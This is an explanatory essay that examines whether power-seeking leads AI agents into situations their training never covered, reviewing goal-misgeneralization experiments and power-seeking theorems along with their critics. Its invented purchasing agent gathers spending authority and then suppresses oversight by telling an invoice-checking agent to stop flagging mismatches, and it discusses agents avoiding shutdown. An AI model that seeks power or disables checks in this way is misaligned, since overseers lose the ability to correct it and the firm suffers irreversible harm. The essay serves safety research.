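# How power-seeking can lead AI agents into situations their training never covered

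## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Developers train many AI agents by letting a program act in a large number of situations and strengthening the behaviour that scores well. Training cannot cover every situation an agent will meet later, so its behaviour in new ones depends on what it happened to learn. AI safety researchers have described one way this can go wrong, in which the agent stays competent but works towards a goal that its developers did not intend. They have also argued that capable agents with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and influence and to keep their options open. The argument built on these ideas is that an agent that gains power may reach positions unlike anything in its training, and may act on a wrongly learned goal there, where it can do the most harm.

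### An invented purchasing agent

In this invented example, a manufacturing firm trains an AI agent to buy office supplies and spare parts, in orders of at most €500. The agent's *state* at any moment is everything about the situation that bears on its next choice: the open requests, the stock on the shelves, suppliers' prices, the money left this month and the agent's own permissions. The agent then takes an *action*, such as asking for a quote or placing an order. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The firm uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and receives a number, the *reward*, for how well it did. An experienced buyer checks each order and awards one point if it gives a department what it needs at a fair price. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run of decisions.

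The *training states* are the states that the agent visited during training. Here they are thousands of small orders, and in all of them the agent reported to a human buyer and nobody reported to the agent. An *unfamiliar state* is one that the agent did not visit during training and that differs from the training states in ways that matter to the choice. A request for a type of screw that the agent never bought before does not count, because the difference is trivial.

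Two years later the agent runs the annual purchasing budget, negotiates contracts that bind the firm for several years, and assigns work to other software agents, including one that checks invoices. It got this role partly because the firm was pleased with it and partly because it kept asking for higher spending limits, which helped it fill orders. Suppose the agent learned a slightly wrong goal from the small orders, to close requests without a dispute rather than to get departments what they need at a fair price. On small orders both goals led to the same behavior, since the only way to avoid a dispute was to buy the right item at a fair price. Now that it controls the budget, the agent can also avoid disputes by rewriting the rules on what departments may request, or by telling the invoice-checking agent to stop flagging mismatches.

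### Goal misgeneralization

The best-known demonstration of this kind of error comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. A program generates its widely varied levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

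The reward was not flawed, since the agent received it only for reaching coins. But in training, running to the right earned exactly the same reward as reaching the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. A further test supports the view that the agent had learned to run right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not aiming for the wall itself. The failure was only partial, since the agent missed the moved coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see coins would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

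The example shows *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. In specification gaming, by contrast, the reward itself is faulty. If the firm had given its agent a point for every order placed, useful or not, filling the warehouse with printer paper would have been specification gaming, because each order would have earned a point.

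The competence condition separates goal misgeneralization from ordinary breakdown. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes in the new environment. One is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, and the other is that it comes from a "device" following some fixed rule. They average over the candidate reward functions, weighted by prior plausibility, to get a probability p_agt(τ), and over the candidate rules in the same way to get p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, where the researchers could compute both, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a single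 route and moved at random when off it. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice people judge by the agent's behavior.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and add that the system must be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little further tuning. If it can't, it has failed for lack of ability. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system does well at that goal in a given setting. The system doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire it.

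One experiment shows both failures. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training a partner bot that knew the order often went ahead of it. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a fairly harmless failure of competence. When they replaced the partner with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past rewards. It scored far less than the 0 or 1 it would usually have scored by standing still or moving at random.

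So making an agent more skilled may not help, and can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why, using the example of an agent that plans with two learned components, one predicting what its actions will lead to and one estimating how much reward the result will bring. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy, but they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome if its reward estimates are systematically biased.

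Describing agents as having goals outside their training states is of little use unless they behave consistently there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small mazes. They trained 108 agents to walk to an object of a particular shape and colour, with only that object in the maze, and then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs. If an agent has consistent preferences, a single score per object should be enough to predict which of two objects it reaches more often. Scores fitted on part of the data predicted this correctly for about 90% of the remaining pairs. These are toy environments and the agents chose only between shapes and colours, but their training had not required them to rank the objects consistently.

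### Instrumental convergence

One possible explanation for why an agent would come to control budgets and other agents is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, serve a wide range of final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake). Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show drives towards protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) on the same paper, he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess, which has a reason to prevent people from switching it off because it can't play chess while it is off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form, which is that certain instrumental values would raise the chances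 of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns but no drive to do so. He also limits the thesis. An agent that can't easily get or use resources may not find it worth the effort to gather more, and equally powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways he considers poorly understood. The thesis also doesn't make particular actions predictable, since a clever agent may find ways to get resources that nobody else thought of.

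Bostrom closes with a warning that applies directly to the purchasing agent. Someone might set things up so that behaving well is the best way for an agent to achieve its goal. If the agent then entered a situation where behaving badly served that goal better, its conduct would change at once, even though its goal had stayed the same. Goal misgeneralization adds a further difficulty, because good conduct in training may leave the developers unable to tell which goal the agent has.

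### The four premises

As a sequence of premises, the argument runs:

1. Many goals favour gaining power, that is, the ability to achieve a range of goals from the state one is in.
2. An agent that acts on this leaves its training states, because powerful positions are missing from training.
3. Training does not settle what the agent's learned goal demands in those positions.
4. Actions in those positions have large effects that are hard to undo.

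**Conclusion:** goal misgeneralization is worst where the agent is most dangerous.

Each premise can be false while the others are true, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim that power is useful for many goals is instrumental convergence applied to power in general. A larger budget would help the purchasing agent whether it is trying to serve the departments or merely to close requests. Mathematical versions of the claim quantify power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) summarizes an earlier result that, in environments an agent can observe completely, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and keeps it alive. The premise could fail for an agent with a narrow goal. If the purchasing agent cares only about the current order, next year's budget is of no use to it. The premise could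 also be true but predict little. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis can't predict what the agent will choose. The same paper argues that predictions should be better where an agent has the chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

An agent's own actions can take it outside its training states. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs, as when a system that recommends content alters the mix of users it then has to serve. The purchasing agent does something similar each time it obtains a higher spending limit, because it then handles a request that it could not have handled before. However, the firm might have trained the agent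 in simulation to manage large budgets and supervise other agents, in which case the powerful positions would be among the training states. An agent can also face unfamiliar decisions without having sought power, because a firm may promote it.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) formally describes what training leaves open. It divides all states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not, and defines a *training-compatible goal* as any goal under which the agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal. In CoinRun, these include goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. Rearranging the rewards that a goal assigns to unvisited states does not change the rewards the agent received in training, so on the paper's account the rearranged goal is also training-compatible.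 Similarly, the buyer's careful checks of small orders are compatible with both "meet the departments' needs" and "close requests without a dispute", as long as both goals call for the same purchases.

Even when several goals fit the training, the agent may be more likely to learn some than others. Learning algorithms have inductive biases, or built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and these may happen to favour the intended goal. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the idea of goal misgeneralization shows only that an agent could learn either the intended goal or a different one, and does not predict which it will learn. The training method can also matter. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly varied environments misgeneralized, while methods that choose environments by *regret*, the gap between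 the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets, were more robust.

The last premise concerns the world around the agent more than the agent itself. A *high-leverage state* is one in which a single action has large effects. The firm can return a wrong box of screws, but if the agent signs a ten-year exclusive contract because the supplier never disputes anything, the firm may be stuck with it. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. But an agent can hold a powerful position in which few of its actions are final, for example if the firm requires a second signature on long contracts or insists on a right to cancel.

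"Worst" in the conclusion could mean that errors are more frequent in powerful positions or that each error does more harm there. The premise about effects supports only the claim about harm. Whether errors are also more frequent depends on how much powerful positions differ from the training states, and on whether the learned goal diverges from the intended one in those positions.

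## What power is and why many goals favour it

Testing whether many goals favour gaining power requires a definition of power that works without knowing which goal an agent has. Turner, Smith and colleagues proposed one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), and most later theorems on the subject build on their work. The paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Each has a finite number of states and actions, and gives the probability of each next state for every action the agent might take. The agent always knows which state it is in.

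### A formula for power

In this model the power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state and represents one possible goal. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect under R, starting from state s, so it measures how well the agent could do at one goal. E averages this value over many reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution that the analyst chooses, to measure how well the agent could do at goals in general.

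The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The weights of all later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor in front divides by that sum, which turns the total into an average per step and keeps power between 0 and 1 whenever rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of n end states and must then stay there forever. Each state's reward is an independent, uniform random draw between 0 and 1. The best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward, M, which earns a discounted total of γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of power reduces this to M, so the power of the starting state is the average value of M, the highest of n random draws. The chance that all n draws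 fall below x is xⁿ, which gives an average of n/(n + 1).

| End states within reach | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |
| 99 | 99/100 |

The gains shrink quickly. Going from one end state to three adds 0.25 to the agent's power, while going from nine to ninety-nine adds only 0.09. Options the agent can't keep also add less power. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state that it must leave immediately. For a very patient agent, that position has a power of 7/12, which is more than the power of having one end state and less than that of having two.

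V* assumes perfect play, which can give odd results. Some policy would have the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent could reach five end states, but it can reach two of them only through two particular actions among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, it has 3/4, and if it finds the other two, it has 5/6. An agent can thus gain power by learning, without any change in its surroundings. The purchasing agent would gain power by working out how the firm approves contracts, even if its permissions stayed the same.

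### What "most goals" means

The power of a state depends on which goals go into the average. If the average includes only goals that reward being switched off, the switched-off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing each goal with versions of it that assign the same rewards to different states.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with a simplified moment from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. A goal can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four, which makes going right optimal. The count is the same for any three different numbers because two of the three outcomes lie to the right.

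The theorem generalizes this. Suppose the agent must choose between actions a and b, and every possible future after b has a counterpart after a, meaning that some relabelling that swaps states in pairs turns the futures after b into a subset of those after a. Suppose also that the agent can't reach the states that follow these actions by another route. Then for any reward function and any discount rate, a is optimal for most rearrangements of the rewards. If a reward function makes b strictly better, swapping its rewards according to the relabelling produces one that makes a strictly better, and different reward functions always produce different results. So the goals that favour b cannot outnumber those that favour a.

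"Most" is therefore weaker here than in ordinary speech. It means that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour a as favour b, so the two counts can be equal. If a also offers something useful that b has no counterpart for, then a has a strict majority for at least some reward functions, but this version of the theorem doesn't give the size of that majority.

A second theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward over the very long run. Such agents tend to head for the part of the environment with more places to settle, and they tend not to settle in any given end state when others are available. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single end state, so for most goals an optimal agent of this kind avoids it. In the full Pac-Man game, staying alive leaves thousands of possible final board configurations, compared with one for dying immediately.

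An option can give an agent more power and still be optimal for only a minority of goals, so these results are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a fork where one road leads to three end states and the other leads more directly to two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first road has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But for two thirds of goals, the best end state is on the direct road, and the agent has no reason to take the detour. The road with more power is therefore optimal for only a third of goals. For the purchasing agent, a broader role would be a detour of this kind if it delayed the orders the agent cares about and added nothing it needed.

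Turner and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the mathematics, because real-world agents rarely see the whole state of their environment and learned policies are rarely optimal. Irregular randomness in the environment can break the exact symmetry between futures that the proofs require.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set of outcomes B if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, some rearrangement of that setting makes B more likely than A. If there are n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the small Pac-Man example n is 2, which matches the count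 of four against two.

Many procedures pass this test, including one that picks an outcome at random and one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever the setting, does not pass. The tendency arises because the settings can steer the decision and survival leaves more outcomes to steer towards.

Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a harder case, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions that score the final screen would make an optimal player leave. A learning algorithm can show this tendency only if it can find the way out. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could not, so its player would have stayed in the first room whatever the rewards.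 Go-Explore, an algorithm built for games with rare rewards, can probably learn to finish in many parts of the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will in general be easier to retarget, because a useful algorithm can learn whatever task its developers choose. If so, the tendency to seek power should become stronger as training improves. They did not train agents to test this argument.

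The result also depends on whether the settings assign rewards to actions or to final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge dies unless it presses "down" first. If the settings reward the first button press, most of them lead to death, because four of the five buttons kill the player. If they reward where the player ends up, most of them favour pressing "down" and surviving. Turner and Tadepalli are concerned about agents that can be retargeted across final outcomes, which they also consider more useful. But the mathematics doesn't determine which of the two cases fits a particular trained agent.

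### From what helps to what an agent pursues

Bostrom infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this inference fails because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Fears of an existential catastrophe depend on the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

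In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states. A state may seek power without wiping out rival states, because it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of their people.

The theorems avoid part of this objection. They count the goals for which an action is optimal, not those for which more power would merely be useful, so they already account for any drawback included in the model. But a model may leave out the drawbacks that matter. The theorems also concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad adds that power in their sense is just a good position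 from which to pursue one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to drink green tea. Keeping options open might also count against disempowering people, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

This seems right as an objection to deriving catastrophe from the theorems alone. It is a weaker objection to the premise here, which requires only that agents gain enough power to end up in situations their training did not cover. Thorstad's scruples stop him from robbing a bank because that is plainly wrong. But the purchasing agent got its larger budget by asking for it, and an agent with good scruples could have done the same.

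### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the theorem can also favour harmless behaviour. In the example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave, and nothing happens there except harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the theorem, entering Dreamland is then optimal for most rearrangements of any reward function.

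If this conclusion is right, telling agents about Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI safe. Anyone who rejects it will presumably say that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, and would value the whole network about as much as a single shutdown state. Thorstad sympathises with that response, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states, which was the original reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

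The best reply is probably that raw states are the wrong thing to count. Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of Montezuma's Revenge suggests an alternative. In one version, the reward depends only on which items the player holds at the end. Each kind of item has a fixed value, and the rearrangements swap the values of keys, swords, torches and amulets. An agent that can explore the neighbouring rooms and values swords more than keys has a reason to leave the first room, because it can find a sword only outside. Adding a thousand empty rooms would not change this count, since the player can't pick up anything in them. Similarly, however many states Dreamland contains, it offers nothing to an agent whose goal concerns spare parts.

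This reply requires someone to decide which features of the world an agent's goal is likely to be about, and the theorem can't supply that information. It seems reasonable to expect that agents that firms train to do things in the world will have goals about the world, and money, permissions and access to other systems help with many of those goals. But that is a judgement about training, and much of the argument depends on it rather than on the theorem.

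### Whether permuted goals say anything about a real agent

The deepest objection concerns the rearrangements. Thorstad describes a small environment in which an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has, so it will shut itself down.

Thorstad doubts that slightly different training would have given this agent one of the other arrangements, as a defender who calls it lucky might argue. A man who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her could not easily have ended up with the two numbers swapped. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, the great majority of rearrangements favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent with a reasonable capacity for learning values, trained in a reasonable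 though imperfect way, might not easily have ended up with very different values.

Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their remaining claim is that someone with no information about how an agent ranks the outcomes open to it should not expect the ranking to favour those that leave it with little power. How far this applies depends on how much of the ranking was settled in training. The old lady example is persuasive because nearly everyone's upbringing covers helping and robbing people. In their shutdown theorem for trained agents, Krakovna and Kramar accordingly rearrange only the rewards of states that were never visited in training. This answers the objection that the rearrangements ignore training altogether, but not Thorstad's suggestion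 that good values, once learned, would carry over to new situations.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow starts from ignorance about an agent's goals and finds that rather little follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a score for how well it would satisfy Sia. The scores all have the same expected value, are distributed symmetrically around it, and are independent of one another.

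In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would bring it vast resources. With three or more acts a bias appears, but it favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution. If an act leads to one outcome for certain, its expected utility is the score of that outcome. If an act leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of four scores, which varies only half as much as a single score. The act with the certain outcome is therefore more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

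Gallow does not think that this bias supports the usual list of instrumental goals. An agent that improves its own thinking leaves *more* to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. Staying alive may also leave more to chance if the agent is disruptive. Gallow does find two further biases when an agent makes a sequence of choices, one towards keeping its present desires and one towards acts that offer more choices later. The second is consistent with the work of Turner and colleagues. But Gallow does not equate having more choices with having power in the ordinary sense, and points out that more choices take longer to consider and may make others resentful.

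The difference comes mainly from what counts as an outcome. In the Pac-Man example, an apple is worth the same however Pac-Man gets it. Gallow's outcomes include the choice that led to them, so Sia may prefer calculating digits of π without interruption to stopping to seize resources, even if the resources would let it calculate more digits later. This is a fair point about real decisions, but Gallow also treats the scores of any two worlds as independent, even if the worlds differ in a single digit of π. The fairly consistent preferences in Brown and Young's mazes suggest that trained goals are unlikely to be so disorderly. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

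### When the prediction becomes stronger

Christian Tarsney wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly in response to Gallow and to *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of Thorstad's case. He also imagines an agent with random goals but assumes less about them, and does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent. He does assume that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that every pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

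Tarsney defines an agent's power in terms of the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives "wider" four meanings and proves what an agent with random goals would do in each case.

| How the wider range relates to the narrower one | What an agent with random goals does |
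|---|---|
| It includes the narrower range and more | Chooses the wider range more often than not, but not always |
| It extends beyond the narrower range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the wider range |
| It includes a copy of the narrower range with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Is at least as likely to choose the wider range |
| It extends beyond such a relabelled copy in every direction | Chooses the wider range more often than not, but not always |

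With a spending limit of €5,000, the purchasing agent can still place every order it could place with a limit of €500, so the higher limit can't hurt it and may help, unless it brings audits that slow down small orders. Survival works in a similar way, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

These results concern whether an agent will pursue what would help it. If the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, it gives every such agent strictly better prospects, so each will accept at least some small risk to get it. How much risk an agent will accept depends on its goals.

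Most real choices, though, close off some possibilities while opening others, and there may then be no way to rank the agent's options by power that helps predict its choice. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, where it can rule the disaster out, because the second leaves a 1/12 risk. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, we can't say which position it will choose, or which offers more power in any sense that would help predict its choice.

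The difficulty disappears with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Nothing is better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever it wants, because it can pick its favourite outcome. Absolute power is hardly possible in practice, but the value of a position changes smoothly with the lotteries it offers, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to give better predictions about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. He expects it to be much less informative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value.

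Even then, an agent that would benefit from absolute power may not try for it. Suppose the agent's favourite outcome has a utility of 1, its worst has a utility of 0, and it expects 0.6 if it carries on as before. If a failed attempt leads to its worst outcome, trying for absolute power is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%. If failure returns it to where it was, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Tarsney leaves the realistic version of this calculation to later work. He also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power as such, in which case no theorem of this kind could predict its choice with certainty. But if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

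More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. In his sense, each of them has absolute power over the order. People start to compete for power once they want different things and refuse to give way. A purchasing department, for example, would refuse to give way if its agent started to rewrite the rules on what the agent may buy.

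The first premise of the argument about unfamiliar states is therefore strongest for an agent that is already close to overwhelming power, which is also the hardest kind of position for developers to include in training. The premise is weaker for the many small steps that would take an agent there from a €500 limit. Each step has drawbacks and alternatives, and whether the agent takes it depends on its goals and on what its developers allow.

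## How an agent comes to leave its training states

The second premise of the argument is that an agent that seeks power will leave its training states. This is not obvious, because under some conditions an agent would never leave them. Suppose the agent starts in a training state and acts as it did at the end of training, and its environment works as it did before. The next state could then also have come up in training, and so could every state after that.

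Rare chance events are an exception. If a supplier goes bankrupt in one run out of 10,000, and the purchasing agent trained for 10,000 runs, it has a 37% chance of never having seen a bankruptcy. But chance events don't tend to put the agent in powerful positions, and longer training leaves fewer of them unseen.

The difficulty applies to power-seeking in particular. Suppose that during training the purchasing agent could already ask for a higher spending limit and had many chances to do so. If asking helped, it learned to ask, and situations with a higher limit became training states. Otherwise, it learned not to ask and will continue not to. So if every option that leads to power was open during training, an interest in power can't take the agent out of its training states until something else changes.

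### Longer runs

Sometimes an agent leaves its training states only because it runs for longer than it did in training. Developers usually train agents in runs of limited length, so states that take longer to reach never occur in training. If every training run ended when the purchasing agent sent its request for a higher spending limit, the agent never had to decide how to spend the extra money.

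Shah and colleagues showed this effect in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that initially holds five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained some agents in 25-step runs, during which monsters are almost always present, and then tested them in 200-step runs. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step runs had already encountered the grid without monsters, and they played almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step runs.

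The agents reached the unfamiliar states by doing well at what they had learned, with no change to the game's rules or their policy. Longer training runs solved the problem, but they are much more expensive for an agent meant to work for months.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, OpenAI observed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured, and it paused access. It restored limited access after building new evaluations and adding monitoring of whole runs. The episode only loosely supports the idea that longer runs lead agents out of their training states. OpenAI partly attributes the failures to a persistent model having more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which would be true even if it never met an unfamiliar state. The failures may also have occurred in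 situations that the training covered but the evaluations did not.

### Small deviations that add up

Real agents don't act exactly as they learned to in training. They make small mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, so its training states are the ones the expert visited. A self-driving car that learned from recordings of a good driver has mostly seen the middle of the lane. If it drifts to one side, it has few examples of how to get back.

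*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step while it is still in states the expert visited. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t then makes T − t + 1 steps wrong. Weighting these totals by their probabilities and adding them up gives roughly εT²/2 mistakes, which is within the paper's bound of εT². If ε is 1 in 1,000 and the task has 100 steps, the agent makes about 4.9 mistakes per task on average in this worst case, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

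*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems produce this quadratic growth, and shows how to reduce it. If ε is the error rate in the states that the agent *itself* visits, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, lets the learned policy act, records what the expert would have done in each state it reaches, and retrains with these examples added to the data. After several rounds, the data also covers states that the agent's own mistakes lead to. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

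An agent that learns by reinforcement already trains on the consequences of its own mistakes, so this problem should be smaller for the purchasing agent than for a pure imitator. But it still depends on u, which stays small if the expert could correct a mistake within a few steps. If one wrong action does damage for the rest of the task, as a bad ten-year contract would, u can grow in proportion to T, making the bound quadratic again.

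An agent's compounding mistakes can take it out of its training states even when the environment doesn't change. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how errors drive the learner into states that the expert rarely demonstrated, where it is even more likely to make mistakes. These mistakes don't push the agent towards power in particular. It might reach a powerful position by chance, but it will usually just look incompetent.

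### Continued learning

If an agent goes on learning while it is in use, its policy changes, and the argument that it will keep revisiting the same states no longer applies. Shah and colleagues studied this in Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns a point for every tree it chops down. The grid measures 10 × 10 squares and starts with ten trees. Whenever fewer than ten are standing, a new one may grow at a random empty spot. The chance of this at each step is

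r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log(11))

where n is the number of trees still standing.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree at each step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.000001 |

Trees regrow more slowly as the agent chops more of them down. Once none are left, a new one takes a million steps on average to appear. Chopping sustainably therefore earns the most reward in the long run.

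The agent learned continuously and the researchers never reset the grid, so they count all its experience up to a given moment as its training. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped, so the grid stayed full. As its skill improved, its reward went up, but it also learned to chop when only one to three trees were left. In most of the 256 copies of the environment, it cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last trees alone, and the forest recovered. By the end it rarely chopped when six or fewer trees were standing, and the grid usually held between six and nine.

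The reward was correct. But until the collapse, the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well. As the agent became more skilled, it destroyed the conditions under which chopping as fast as possible had worked.

The agent did learn the right lesson in the end, but it could recover only because there was a tiny chance that a tree would grow on an empty grid. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover. An agent better at planning might well have avoided cutting down the forest, but only if it had learned how regrowth works before it was skilled enough to prevent it.

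The experiment shows that skill alone can take an agent into unfamiliar states. It is not evidence about power-seeking, since an agent on an empty grid has less power than it had before.

### New tools and better plans

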